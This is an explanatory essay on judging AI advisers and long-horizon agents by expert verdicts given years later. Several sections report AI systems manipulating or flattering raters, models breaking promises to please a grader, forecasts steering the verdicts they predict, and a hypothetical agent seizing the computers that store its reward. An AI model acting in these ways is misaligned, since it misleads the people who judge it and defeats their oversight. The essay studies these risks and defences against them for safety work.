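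| Claude Opus 4.6 and 5.5 | Papers | Share rated acceptable falls by 52 percentage points | Guo |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash and Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Papers | Share rated acceptable falls by 53 percentage points | Guo |

Newer judges are not always harsher or closer to human opinion. On a sample of about two dozen papers, Opus 4.6 rated 82% acceptable and Opus 5.5 rated 12%, while human reviewers rated 31% acceptable. Telling both versions that the conference accepts about 30% of papers widened the gap. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) compared eight judges from two model families and, as Zhang and Yang summarise it, found only one upgrade that reliably improved accuracy.

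Some of this drift may come from judges reading better rather than changing their standards. Guo removed the scores from reviews by the two Opus versions and had each version rate both sets of critiques. The newer version's critiques lowered the share of papers rated acceptable by 35 percentage points on average, regardless of which version did the rating. They listed a median of 27 weaknesses per paper, compared with 12 in the older version's. When another model checked a sample against the papers, it found support for 83% of the newer version's criticisms and 87% of the older one's. So the newer judge probably found more real faults in the same text, which the formula counts as drift because the evidence hasn't changed.

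Zhang and Yang tested whether differences in knowledge explain the gap by giving old and new judges the same list of facts about each proposal. The gap hardly changed. They then sorted the failures by how the organisers can respond. If a new judge is simply harsher or more lenient, the organisers can adjust its scores. If it ranks the cases differently, no adjustment will recover the old ranking, so they have to rescore everything or keep the old judge. If it doesn't distinguish between cases, they shouldn't use it. Mistral Small 3.2 failed in this last way. It wrote a tailored critique of each proposal but gave 93% of them the same score.

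An average can also hide changes in opposite directions. Gemma 4 was harsher than its predecessor on weak proposals and more lenient on strong ones, so subtracting its average drift would have made many scores worse. Sunkavalli found that adjusting each judge's level with 100 human-scored essays removed the false 133-point decline almost exactly, but only reduced the judges' typical error on individual essays from 191 points to 160.

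Detecting a change takes less work than correcting it. Regrading 20 fixed essays was usually enough to catch four of the five version changes in Sunkavalli's study, though the smallest, 19 points, needed about 100. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) applies the same idea to companies that use an AI judge to monitor a product. When scores fall, either the product or the judge may have changed. In Li's method, the current judge keeps rescoring a fixed set of answers with human labels. Changes to the product can't affect these answers, so if their scores move, the judge has changed. The method detected a real version change in all 60 runs and never attributed it to the product.

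A foundation that checks its judge every week needs a test designed for repeated checks. Li found that the common procedure of repeating an ordinary 5% significance test after every new score raised a false alarm in 75% of runs where nothing had changed.

The simplest protection is to keep the old judge. If the judge is a model with downloadable weights, the foundation can store it for ten years, but a company can withdraw a hosted model at any time. Sunkavalli lost access to Claude Sonnet 4 halfway through the study.

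### How far to trust a later consensus

Medicine has the best records of experts changing their minds. *A decade of reversal* (2013) reviewed ten years of articles in a leading medical journal. Of the 363 that tested standard care, 146 found it no better than a lesser or older treatment, 138 reaffirmed it, and the rest were inconclusive, according to HospiMedica's *Reversal of established medical practice common*.

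*A comprehensive review of randomized clinical trials in three medical journals* (Herrera-Perez, Haslam and colleagues, 2019) identified 396 such reversals among 3,017 randomised trials, or 13%. But 1,373 of those trials tested new treatments, so they couldn't have found a reversal. Among trials of established practices, the share was 24%. For cancer care, *The frequency of medical reversals in a cross-sectional analysis* counted 64 reversals in 495 trials of established practices, or 13%. These figures don't measure the share of all medical practice that is wrong, because researchers are more likely to test treatments they doubt.

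Compression stockings are a typical example. National guidelines recommended them to prevent blood clots after a stroke. In a trial of about 2,500 patients, clots formed in 10.0% of those who wore thigh-length stockings and 10.5% of those who didn't, and the stockings caused more adverse events. These results would give a doctor from before the trial good reason to change her mind without changing her standards, which makes this a case of correction by evidence, the first bracket of the formula.

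If experts reject an old recommendation using only the old evidence, their standards have changed, which could reflect either fashion or progress. Few trials had tested stockings in stroke patients when the guidelines recommended them, and a modern panel might object to so few trials without knowing the later trial's result. Regrading can separate a change of standards from new evidence, but people still have to argue over whether the new standards are better.

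The correction can be wrong too. Systematic reviews, which combine all the relevant studies, confirmed 53% of Herrera-Perez and colleagues' reversals. For the others, the reviews were inconclusive or didn't exist. *Reproducibility of Published Randomized Controlled Trial Results in Cardiovascular Surgery* describes an earlier review of 158 practices in intensive care. Researchers had tried to reproduce the original result for only 66 of them, and the new result was inconsistent with the original for 56% of those. Consensus can also rest on studies that journals later withdraw. In *Investigating the impact of trial retractions on the healthcare evidence ecosystem*, removing retracted trials reversed the direction of the result in 8.4% of the affected meta-analyses.

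For the foundation, ten more years of expert opinion are worth much less than one good test. If a large trial shows that project A's vaccine doesn't work, the panel's view of the vaccine deserves a lot of trust. No trial will compare funding A with funding B, so the panel's view of that choice deserves less trust and is closer to doctors' opinion of compression stockings before anyone tested them.

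### Whose standards should count?

Suppose another funder paid for project B, and everyone in 2036 agrees on the results. On a scale from 0 to 9, A scores 8 for science and 3 for benefit to patients, while B scores 5 and 6. The foundation gave science 60% of the weight in 2026, but the 2036 panel gives it 40%.

| | Project A | Project B |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 weights | 6.0 | 5.4 |
| 2036 weights | 5.0 | 5.6 |

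The adviser's choice was right by the standards of the time but wrong by the later ones, even though nobody disputes the facts about either project.

Judging by the standards at the time of the decision is fairer to the adviser, which could not have known that its instructions would change. It also gives forecasters a clearer question. But later judges may find it hard to apply standards they no longer hold, and if the old standards left out a serious harm, it will be missing from the verdict too.

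Hanson prefers the opposite for his historians. On Overcoming Bias he suggests that they use their own future values, because this is probably easier than trying to judge by ours. The cost is that forecasts then mix two predictions. Suppose a forecaster thinks A has a 70% chance of winning under the 2026 standards and 40% under patient-centred ones, and sees a 30% chance that the panel will adopt the latter. Her forecast is

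0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.61

Someone who reads only the 0.61 can't tell whether she has doubts about the vaccine or about the panel.

The foundation can avoid the choice by asking for both verdicts and scoring separate forecasts of each. If the panel also publishes its ratings for science and for benefit to patients, anyone can apply other weights later. An audit of whether the adviser did its job in 2026 should use the 2026 standards, while a new adviser that will make decisions in 2036 should learn from old cases judged by the standards it will have to meet. The experiment at Duke is some evidence that the two verdicts won't always conflict. The researchers' weights for qualities such as originality and clarity didn't change significantly between rounds, though three weeks is a short time for values to change.

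Judges a century from now may be too different to answer the question at all. Historians in 2126 might live in a world without infectious disease and see little point in comparing a vaccine with a diagnostic test, or they might care mainly about how the projects treated laboratory animals. They could still produce a rating, as Mistral Small 3.2 produced scores. They might also side with the winners of old arguments, as one of Hanson's readers feared.

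The organisers can check whether standards have changed by including old cases that everyone in 2026 considered clearly good or clearly bad. If the later judges can't tell them apart, their other verdicts probably don't answer the original question, and the organisers should cancel that question and return the forecasters' stakes. The check is less useful if the judges can tell them apart but prefer the ones that experts in 2026 thought were bad, because the judges may no longer understand what the question meant or may have noticed something that everyone in 2026 missed.

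## Can an AI influence the people who will judge it?

Regrading old cases might show that the 2036 panel is more generous than the 2026 panel was, but not whether the adviser caused the change. By 2036 the panel's members will have spent ten years in a field that the adviser's recommendations helped shape. *Judge manipulation* means raising a verdict by influencing the judges, or the information they use, instead of improving the result. Training on late verdicts can reward manipulation even if nobody wants it and the system doesn't intend it.

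### Two ways to raise a rating

Let a be the adviser's action, such as a recommendation and the text that supports it. The action affects the result, o. It also affects the judges' state, j, which covers what they believe and value, which records they read, and who they are. The verdict V depends on both o and j, so a small change in the action changes the verdict by

dV/da = (∂V/∂o)(do/da) + (∂V/∂j)(dj/da)

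The first term is the gain from a better result, which is what the foundation wants. The second is the gain from a change in the judges. Training uses only the total, so it rewards both.

Suppose an extra hour of analysis improves a project's expected result by 0.3 points and raises the panel's rating by half as much, 0.15 points. If an extra hour spent making the writing more persuasive raises the rating by 0.2 points without improving the result, training on these ratings will favour persuasive writing over analysis.

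The second term isn't always harmful. An adviser that explains how to spot a weak clinical trial also changes the judges' state, and this will help them judge better. But the reward is the same whether the judges have learned something or been misled.

A longer delay gives an AI adviser more ways to influence the people who will judge it. Someone who rates a recommendation the same day is influenced mainly by its text. Over ten years, the adviser's reasoning can spread through papers and lectures to future panel members. If the adviser also writes progress summaries, these may end up in the panel's file. Its recommendations can also affect who joins the panel.

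An AI adviser can change the makeup of the panel that will judge it without making any misleading statements. Suppose 4,000 experts are eligible for the panel in 2026, half of them in vaccines and half in diagnostics. Each of the adviser's 1,000 grants over the next ten years adds one more expert. If 80% of the grants go to vaccine projects, vaccine researchers will make up 2,800 of 5,000 experts, or 56%. Their chance of holding a majority on a randomly drawn panel of nine rises from 50% to 64%. If experts favour their own field, the adviser's early preference for vaccines will have improved its later ratings.

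### Selection without intention

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) studies learning systems that change their own data. A news recommender, for example, can get better at predicting clicks by learning what its readers like or by making its readers more predictable. The researchers asked whether training a system only on its immediate reward can keep it from changing its readers in this way.

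One experiment used a simple game in which a learner either cooperates or defects in each round. Defecting earns 0.5 more than cooperating in the current round but lowers the next round's reward by 1. A learner trained only on the current round's reward should therefore defect, and ordinary learners did.

The researchers then trained many learners at once and regularly replaced the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. The learners often cooperated, giving up reward now for a better position later, even though each was still trained only on reward from the current round. The selection step favoured learners that had put themselves in a good position, whatever the reason. One standard algorithm sometimes learned to cooperate even without selection, because its past and present actions were correlated.

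In a simulated news service, the same selection step made recommenders accurate sooner, but it also changed readers' interests faster and further. This extra change appeared only in recommenders that were more than 60% accurate. The simulation assumed that recommendations affect readers' interests, so it isn't evidence about how easily real readers' interests change.

If the foundation tried several advisers and kept those that received the best verdicts, that would be a similar selection process. An adviser that writes in a style the panel finds convincing would tend to be kept, even if it had no representation of the panel.

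### Judged by the person it changed

Late verdicts are attractive because people often know better afterwards. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, show how this can go wrong when a system can change the preferences by which people judge it. In one of their examples, an AI system can show conspiracy theories to Bob, who doesn't want to see them. He would rate the first one −100, but it turns him into a believer who rates every one at 100. Count doing nothing as 0. Over three steps, the total reward for showing him conspiracy theories is

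rated at each step: −100 + 100 + 100 = 100

rated at the end: 100 + 100 + 100 = 300

If the system shows him only one, a rating based on his original preferences is −100, while a rating given afterwards is 100. Waiting for the verdict therefore means the system gains from the manipulation sooner, and gains more. Carroll and colleagues describe rewards based on people's final preferences as a "carte blanche" for influence, because people's earlier views no longer count.

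Using people's initial preferences instead removes the direct reward for changing them, but it also ignores any later improvement in those preferences. The foundation, for instance, would apply the 2026 standards forever. A system that uses initial preferences can also still influence people in ways they come to regret. In another example, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate a poet's life. A system that serves his initial ambition would push him into that life and keep him there.

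A third option is to use the preferences people would have had if the system had done nothing. The foundation would then judge its adviser by the standards a 2036 panel would have reached without it. This lets standards progress, but it discards anything the panel rightly learned from the adviser. Someone must also work out what those standards would have been.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives and conclude that each either permits unwanted influence or is too cautious to be practical. The most cautious allows a policy only if it is at least as good as inaction under every set of preferences that people could come to hold. In many cases, the only such policy is to do nothing.

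Earlier verdicts would leave less time for an AI's influence to affect the verdict. MONA, a training method covered in the next section, limits how far ahead a system has reason to plan. But a short horizon can also reward influence whose harms appear later. Clickbait attracts clicks today and loses readers' trust over time, so a recommender trained only on today's clicks will use it. A later verdict would reflect the lost trust, unless the readers who give it have come to prefer clickbait.

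### Forecasts that change the verdict

The adviser can also influence the panel by forecasting its verdict. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls a prediction *performative* if it affects what it predicts. For example, a bank that expects a borrower to default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely.

Suppose the 2036 panel would favour project A with probability 0.6 if it saw no forecast. A published forecast of p changes this to

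0.6 + 0.5 × (p − 0.5)

A forecast of 0.5 has no effect, and each increase of 0.1 above that raises A's chance by 0.05. The table shows the effect of three possible forecasts.

| Published forecast | Chance that the panel then favours A | Expected Brier penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.65 | 0.23 |
| 0.7 | 0.70 | 0.21 |
| 1.0 | 0.85 | 0.15 |

Only a forecast of 0.7 is still correct after the panel has read it, which makes 0.7 a *fixed point*. A developer can reach it by repeatedly retraining the adviser on the results of its last forecasts. Starting from 0.6, the forecast moves to 0.65, then 0.675, and keeps approaching 0.7. Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining settles in this way if outcomes don't respond too strongly to the predictions and the penalty has a suitable shape.

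But the fixed point doesn't have the best score. In this example the expected penalty is 0.35 − 0.2p, so the adviser does best by claiming to be certain, although A's chance is then only 0.85. The Brier score normally rewards honesty, but that depends on the forecast not affecting the verdict. Here, exaggeration makes the verdict more predictable, which lowers the expected penalty by more than misstating the probability raises it. A forecaster who is scored against a later forecaster has a similar reason to exaggerate if she can mislead that person.

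*Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) proves that every strictly proper scoring rule has this problem in some situations. For yes-or-no questions, a scoring rule can keep the best forecast close to a fixed point if there is a known limit on how strongly the forecast affects the outcome. The stakes under such a rule vary enormously. It might pay an expert millions of dollars near a probability of two-thirds and a few cents near one-half. With three or more possible answers, no scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small.

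Other ways of training do lead to fixed points. Retraining can reach one because it treats the last round's outcomes as given, so the model gains nothing from changing them. Oesterheld and colleagues show that prediction markets also end up near a fixed point if each trader has little influence on the price. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) extends the theory to many algorithms that learn as results come in, without the strict conditions that earlier proofs needed.

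An accurate forecast can still have changed the verdict. If the adviser publishes 0.7 in many cases like this one, the panel will favour A in 70% of them, and the adviser will look perfectly calibrated, even though the figure would have been 60% without the forecasts. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) shows more generally that a predictor can shape events while no efficient test can distinguish its predictions from the true outcomes. So even if its adviser's forecasts come true, the foundation can't rule out that they steered the panel.

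There may also be several fixed points. In an example from Oesterheld and colleagues, a newspaper's AI forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run, and readers decide whether to withdraw their money. Forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% would each be accurate if published, so accuracy alone gives no reason to prefer 10%, the forecast most likely to save the bank.

### What happens in trained models

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024) provides early evidence that language models can learn to exploit the people who rate them. Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B, a small and now long outdated model, on ratings from simulated users. In all four types of conversation they tested, the model learned to deceive, manipulate or flatter users when this led to better ratings.

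When only 2% of users were susceptible to manipulation, the model learned to recognise and manipulate them while behaving well with the rest. An average over all users would have mostly hidden the problem. Adding safety training did little to stop the harmful behaviour but improved the model's results on safety tests. Using another language model to remove bad conversations from the training data helped more, but it sometimes led to subtler manipulation.

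In one of the four types, users acted on the model's advice and then gave further ratings based on their experience. The delay didn't prevent manipulation, because the researchers had made the harmful choice pleasant in the short term, which they acknowledge was unrealistic. All the users were also simulated, so the study shows that training can select for manipulation, but not how often this happens with real people. The closest real case is the flattering GPT-4o update of April 2025.

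More recent work examines whether models act on beliefs about their grader, the process that scores their answers. This is hard to measure because a model that pursues a high score and one that does what its developers want behave the same way whenever the grader rewards what the developers want. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) separated the two by changing what models believed. The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, used versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a training run that included no safety training.

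They trained two copies of each version on thousands of invented documents. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task at any cost while OpenAI's leaders want honesty, and the other learned the reverse. Both copies then faced a coding task that they could finish only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor. The table shows how often each copy broke the promise.

| Version of o3 | Told that the grader wants the task finished | Told that the grader wants honesty | Difference |
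|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

A second honesty test gave a similar result. The researchers also tested harmless preferences about coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. Across 14 sets of tasks, the models increasingly sided with the grader over users, OpenAI's leaders and a fictional European law as training went on. Their choices among the other three changed much less, so the models weren't just becoming more responsive to instructions. The increase was clear in two of the four main sets and mixed in the other two.

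Training that rewards cheating seems to strengthen the effect. The open model gpt-oss-120b shifted towards the grader's preferred style by an average of 33 percentage points, while a version that had learned to cheat on coding tests shifted by 86. For Kimi K2.5, another open model, the shifts were 2 and 15 points.

Højmark and colleagues also review results from other models. During the training of Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic found internal signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the model's written reasoning mentioned grading. In Claude Fable 5, altering the model's internal representation of the grader changed its behaviour and lowered its reward. A 2025 study by Schoen and colleagues suggested that training against bad behaviour generalises less well when models are more aware of being graded.

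The o3 study shows that training can make a model's honesty depend on what it believes its judge wants. It doesn't show that o3 would manipulate a panel over ten years, because the results come from one training run and mostly short programming tasks, and the models followed the supposed wishes of an automatic grader instead of trying to change them. The foundation could run a similar test on its adviser by changing what the adviser believes about the 2036 panel while keeping the foundation's instructions the same. If the recommendations change to match the panel's supposed wishes, good verdicts in 2036 won't prove that the adviser was following the foundation's instructions.

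### When money depends on the ruling

People also have reasons to influence late verdicts, especially when they have bet on them. Anyone can buy UMA, the cryptocurrency whose holders vote to settle Polymarket's disputes, so the voters can include people who have bet on the outcome.

A large bet can outweigh the penalty for voting with the minority. Suppose a trader will gain $1 million if a market resolves "yes" and will lose $10,000 if she votes with the minority. Voting "yes" is worth it whenever her vote raises the chance of that result by more than one percentage point, even if she believes the right answer is "no".

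The March 2025 ruling that Ukraine had agreed to a mineral deal was clearly wrong. It is less clear how far pressure from traders influenced the vote, because Polymarket's late advice and the voters' wish to be in the majority may also have affected it.

A dispute in June 2026 involved much more money. Dina (2026), in *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck because nobody can agree*, reported that an interim agreement might not count as the "permanent" peace that the contract required. This wording was unclear, so every holder of a large bet had a reason to argue for the reading that favored them. The report appeared while the dispute was still open, so it doesn't show that anyone corrupted the ruling.

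"Better to fund" leaves the panel far more room for judgment than "permanent" does. If the foundation pays forecasters according to the panel's verdict, they will have a financial stake in it too, and so will the company that sells the adviser. The foundation can at least bar anyone with a stake in the verdict from serving on the panel or preparing its file.

### Hiding the panel and checking the file

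Keeping the panel secret, or drawing it at random in 2036, makes it harder to target particular judges. Suppose somebody can raise an expert's rating by one point. If the nine panel members are known in advance, influencing them raises the average rating by one point. If the foundation will draw the nine from 900 experts, influencing nine of those experts raises the expected average by only 0.01.

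A random draw does not protect against influence that reaches the whole field. In the earlier example, vaccine researchers gained their likely majority on a randomly drawn panel. The foundation could reserve a fixed share of seats for each field, based on the 2026 proportions, but it would then under-represent any field that grew for good reasons. A random draw also prevents forecasters from studying the people whose verdict they are predicting. They have to predict how a typical expert would judge instead, and the random choice of panelists adds noise to their scores.

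Independent evidence protects the panel's file. People with no connection to the adviser would collect the trial results and patient data, using measures that the foundation chose in 2026. This costs money, and some of the measures will turn out to be the wrong ones. The adviser could also still influence the panel's values and membership.

For research funding, the most useful evidence may come from a comparison project. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, suggest funding the project an AI recommends and another chosen at random, then rewarding the AI according to how much better its choice does. The foundation could then compare real results instead of guessing what project B would have achieved. If all grants are the same size, adding a random project to one grant in ten would increase the budget by 10%.

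Armstrong and O'Rourke make this suggestion for an *oracle*, an AI system that only answers questions, and restrict its answers to a short list of safe ones. An adviser that can say only "A" or "B" can't write anything persuasive. But without the adviser's reasons, the foundation would lose most of its ability to find mistakes before spending the money.

The restriction also works only if each answer is scored before the next question is asked, because a series of harmless answers could add up to something harmful. The foundation's adviser will make 1,000 recommendations before it receives its first ten-year verdict, and those recommendations could change the field even if they contain no arguments.

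### A panel that never reads the advice

The foundation could have two panels rate the same projects but show only one of them the adviser's recommendations and reasoning. The average difference between their ratings would show how much reading the advice affects the verdict. Suppose the panels' average ratings are 6.4 and 5.9. If ratings from two nine-member panels differ by chance with a standard deviation of 0.94 per project, as in the earlier example, the standard error of the average difference over 100 projects is about 0.09, so a difference of 0.5 would be far too large to be chance.

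The main drawback is the need for a second set of expert reviews. The second panel also can't judge the adviser's reasoning, only the results. Members of both panels will have lived through the same ten years, so comparing the panels measures the effect of the file but misses any influence that reached both.

Krueger and colleagues tested a defence that might deal with some of this wider influence. They kept moving learners between separate copies of the environment, so that any change one learner made benefited the next learner to arrive. This almost eliminated the unwanted behaviour in the simple game but failed in the simulated news service. To use this defence, a foundation would also need several research communities that don't influence one another, which is hard to imagine in vaccine research.

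### Verdicts on advice that nobody read

Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design, the *counterfactual oracle*, rewards the oracle only for answers that nobody saw. After the oracle answers, a random draw decides whether people read the answer. Usually they do, and the oracle receives a reward of zero whatever happens next. Occasionally the answer stays hidden, and an automatic system later scores it against the facts. The oracle therefore gains nothing by writing an answer that influences its readers. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) makes the same point with a diagram in which the real world, where people read the answer, has no path to the reward.

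Armstrong and O'Rourke tried this with a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 imaginary companies. If nobody read a prediction, the company's profit was unaffected. If people did read it, the profit became 70% of its original value plus 60% of the prediction. A company that would have made 6 therefore made 7.8 if people read a prediction of 6. The network learned to predict profits almost perfectly when nobody read its predictions, but its predictions remained wrong when people did. A system rewarded for being right after people read its predictions would have settled on 10.5 for that company, since 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5.

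In the foundation's case, a counterfactual oracle would report 0.6, which is A's chance with a panel that has seen no forecast. Publishing this forecast would raise A's chance to 0.65, making the forecast slightly wrong. But the foundation wants to know which project experts would prefer on their own judgment, so 0.6 is the right answer for its purpose.

Training only on hidden forecasts leaves much less data. If the foundation hides one forecast in 20, it gets only five useful cases a year out of 100. It also has to make those five decisions without the forecasts. It can't ask a second copy of the adviser instead because, as Armstrong and O'Rourke point out, the first copy could then be predicting a world in which people read the second copy's answer. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) describes a version in which people read every answer, and answers go unread only in the model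 that the system uses for planning. The foundation would then lose no advice, but it would depend on that model being right about how people behave without the forecast.

Armstrong and O'Rourke's argument also requires a scoring system that the oracle can't manipulate, and a human panel may not meet that requirement. Hiding five forecasts prevents those five from influencing the panel, but the members will have read the other 95, which could change how they judge the hidden ones. Published forecasts aren't scored, so training that treats each case separately gives the adviser no direct reason to influence anyone. But if the foundation chooses between advisers by their scores on the hidden cases, it may select one whose published forecasts happened to shift the panel towards its own views. The same kind of selection produced long-term behaviour in Krueger and colleagues' short-sighted learners.

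Hidden forecasts can also serve as a check on an adviser that learns in some other way. Suppose the adviser forecasts 0.7 in many similar cases, and the panel favours the first project 70% of the time when it has read the forecast and 60% of the time when it hasn't. With plenty of published cases for comparison, the number of hidden ones needed to detect this difference at two standard errors is about

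0.6 × 0.4 × (2 / 0.1)² = 96

The foundation could collect that many by hiding one forecast in ten for about ten years. It would then have to wait up to another ten years for the verdicts.

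## Can late verdicts supervise agents that work for months?

Suppose the foundation now lets its adviser, which has so far only compared proposals, run projects for a year at a time. It recruits trial sites, moves money between laboratories and decides when to give up on an approach. The adviser is now a *long-horizon agent*, a system that pursues one task through many steps over days, months or longer. A verdict that takes a year is hard to train on, though it seems the natural way to judge such work because much of the value appears only at the end.

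### A thousand projects, one round of feedback

Suppose the agent runs 1,000 year-long projects in parallel, and each gets a verdict when it ends. If they all start in January, all 1,000 verdicts are about the same policy. To find out whether a change to that policy helped, the developer has to run another year of projects. Running more projects in parallel makes each round of feedback more precise but doesn't make it arrive sooner.

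If each round of training removes 20% of the gap between the agent's performance and the best possible performance, then 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%, of the gap remains after ten rounds. Ten rounds take ten days if a task lasts a day, and ten years if it lasts a year. Staggering the start dates of year-long tasks would produce a few verdicts every day, but each would still cover decisions up to a year old.

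By the time a late verdict arrives, the developer has probably moved on to another model. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues tested agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026). When they published the results in August, they were already planning to repeat the work with Opus 5 and Fable 5.

A single verdict also reveals little about which of the agent's decisions mattered. Suppose a project involves 1,000 decisions, and each moves the final rating up or down by about 0.1 points, independently of the others. The variances add up, so the rating has a standard deviation of √1,000 × 0.1, or about 3.2 points. Now suppose that at one particular step, asking a trial site for more data is better than accepting what it sent, by 0.1 points. For this difference to reach two standard errors, the number of projects needed with each option is

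2 × (1,000 × 0.1²) × (2 / 0.1)² = 8,000

That makes 16,000 projects, or 16 years of work. If an overseer instead rated that one step directly, with an error of about 0.5 points each time, each option would need 2 × 0.5² × (2 / 0.1)² = 200 ratings.

In principle, the same 16,000 projects could test all 1,000 decisions at once if the agent varied each one independently. But even if none of the decisions made any difference, about 45 would appear to matter at two standard errors by chance.

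### A reward that changes later

Some AI risk researchers have proposed that the developer give the agent a *provisional reward* immediately, based on a best guess, and revise it whenever new information arrives. This lets the agent start learning before the outcome is known, whereas reward backfilling leaves the reward blank until then.

Suppose reviewers rate one of the agent's plans 6 in 2026, and the developer trains on that number. The vaccine enters a human trial in 2028, which raises the rating to 7. The trial fails in 2031, which lowers it to 3, and the panel settles on 4 in 2036. If the developer trains on the change each time, the rewards add up to the final verdict:

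6 + (7 − 6) + (3 − 7) + (4 − 3) = 4

The sum works out this neatly only if the same model receives every correction. In practice, the model that learned from the 6 would be out of use long before 2031, and the agent would have made many other decisions under its influence.

Supporters expect companies to adopt provisional rewards without much prompting, because these rewards would improve long-range planning without slowing training. Even for hour-long tasks, a company could keep correcting the rewards for as long as it kept learning how the work had turned out.

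One reply is that training on late verdicts might teach a system to care about outcomes months away, which is close to what it would need to become seriously dangerous. If developers can revise any reward at any later date, training favours actions whose reward is high after all revisions. A system could get a high final reward by doing good work, or by accepting low rewards for a while, gaining control of the computers that store them, and then changing the numbers.

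Sceptics of this argument point out that it assumes the system wants reward for its own sake. A system that had learned to care about not hurting people would have no interest in editing its scores. But a correction that arrives months later could strengthen either motive, since both would have led to better behaviour in the case being corrected. The developer can't tell from the late reward alone which motive the system has learned.

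### Long episodes and long-term goals

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith examines this worry in his report *Scheming AIs*. He defines an *episode* as the period over which training directly pressures a system to care about consequences. If an action's results a month later affect how training changes the system, the episode lasts at least a month.

Carlsmith argues that training gives a system no direct reason to care about anything after the episode ends, and even penalises a system that gives up reward within the episode for something later. This holds whether the episode lasts five minutes or a month. He still thinks that longer episodes make longer-term goals somewhat more likely, because a system trained on them gets used to reasoning about distant consequences and becomes better at predicting them. He calls part of this view a hazy intuition, and he has no experiment to support it.

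Month-long episodes can be dangerous even if the system pursues only reward within the month. Such a system still has an incentive to help seize control of the reward process if doing so would increase its reward before the month ends.

For the foundation, the short life of each model limits this danger. If developers stop training a model after six months, a verdict from 2036 can't change it, whatever they had planned to do with their provisional rewards. They can train a later model on the verdict, but that model didn't make the decision and can't affect how it turned out.

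Carlsmith doubts that anyone will train on many year-long episodes, because there isn't enough time. Developers could instead reward short-term behaviour that seems to lead to the long-term result they want. If this works, they will have deliberately created a system with goals that extend beyond its episodes. If it doesn't, the system may only learn to please whoever assesses it.

Early assessments can also miss harms that late ones reveal. An overseer might be able to tell that a plan will make a company successful in three years, but not whether it will harm other people along the way. Somebody who waits three years can see both. Late results are therefore better at separating a good goal from a bad one that looks the same at first, an advantage that the argument about dangerous long-term goals can obscure.

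Some long projects may not need an agent with long-term goals. Carlsmith imagines somebody who wants to make a billion dollars within a year, legally and ethically, but doesn't know how. An AI system suggests one step at a time and aims only for the reward for that step. If its owner can recognise a good step, the steps can lead to a result that he couldn't have planned. Carlsmith thinks that much of the research needed to make AI safe could work this way, since finding bugs or running short experiments doesn't require a system with long-term goals. He accepts that some tasks may be too hard to check step by step, and that developers may get better results by training for the long-term goal directly.

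There is now some evidence for the easier part of this claim. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents look for training methods that reduce faults such as deception and flattery. Each attempt trained a model for about half an hour, and public benchmarks scored the result. The agents' best methods outperformed those of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each. Chen, Wen and Kirchner chose faults that existing benchmarks could measure, and they contrast these with problems where only fallible human judgment is available. Most of the foundation's projects are of the second kind.

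### Do agents need to practise long tasks?

One objection to this arithmetic is that people manage long tasks without thousands of rounds of practice. Nobody trained on moon landings before the first one, and founders run companies for years with the same brains people have always had. An agent with good general skills might not need that much practice either.

On this view, a late verdict can work as a promise. Suppose an owner gives an agent $100,000 and says he will press a reward button if he can later withdraw $1 billion from the account. He will wait a year after the withdrawal before pressing it, so that lawyers and accountants can look for anything illegal. If the agent wants the button pressed, it has to work out which steps matter, so a training algorithm doesn't have to infer them from a single number. The person who made this argument didn't consider the arrangement safe. He expected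 it to make a lot of money until the agent became able to manipulate the owner or take over the button.

People also disagree about how far skills learned on short tasks carry over to long ones. An optimist can point out that a one-month task is 2.6 million times as long as a one-second task, while a two-year task is only 24 times as long as a one-month task. A sceptic can answer that the longer task is often a different task. For example, reducing reported crime over the next 100 minutes has very little to do with reducing it over ten years.

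### Six days of research

Kirgis and colleagues' experiment falls between these extremes. They gave agents the research questions from two AI papers that were not yet public. Each agent had six days, $3,000 of model use and additional computing power to produce a paper. The researchers who wrote the original papers had spent months on the same questions, and they graded the results as if they were reviewing for a conference.

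The agents did all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments. But one paper received a 2 and the other a 1 on a scale from 1 to 6. Before the experiment, the median collaborator had given a 30% chance of at least a "weak accept". One reviewer objected that an agent had concluded that no useful signal existed after a few had failed.

Scores of 2 and 1 would be almost useless as training rewards, but the agents' logs show where the runs went wrong. One agent planned 42 hours of open-ended exploration but settled on a method after five. Both agents dropped their most ambitious ideas within the first ten hours, after quick tests on small datasets, and never fundamentally changed course. An overseer who looked at those early decisions could have given much more useful feedback than a grade on the finished paper. But the researchers read the logs knowing how the runs had ended, so some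 of these mistakes may look more obvious than they were.

The agents also received quick reviews from other AI systems. In about 15 rounds, the agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance. It found many of the faults that the human experts later found, but listed them alongside minor complaints, and the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. One external tool recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents gave that recommendation too much weight.

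Kirgis and colleagues point out that they can't tell how good the strict reviewer was, because both papers deserved rejection and a reviewer that rejects everything would have the same record. The human experts weren't ideal judges, since they knew that AI had written the papers and might have preferred their own approach. Repeating one question with GPT-5.6 Sol produced nearly all the same failures. Newer models may do better, and two papers are a small sample.

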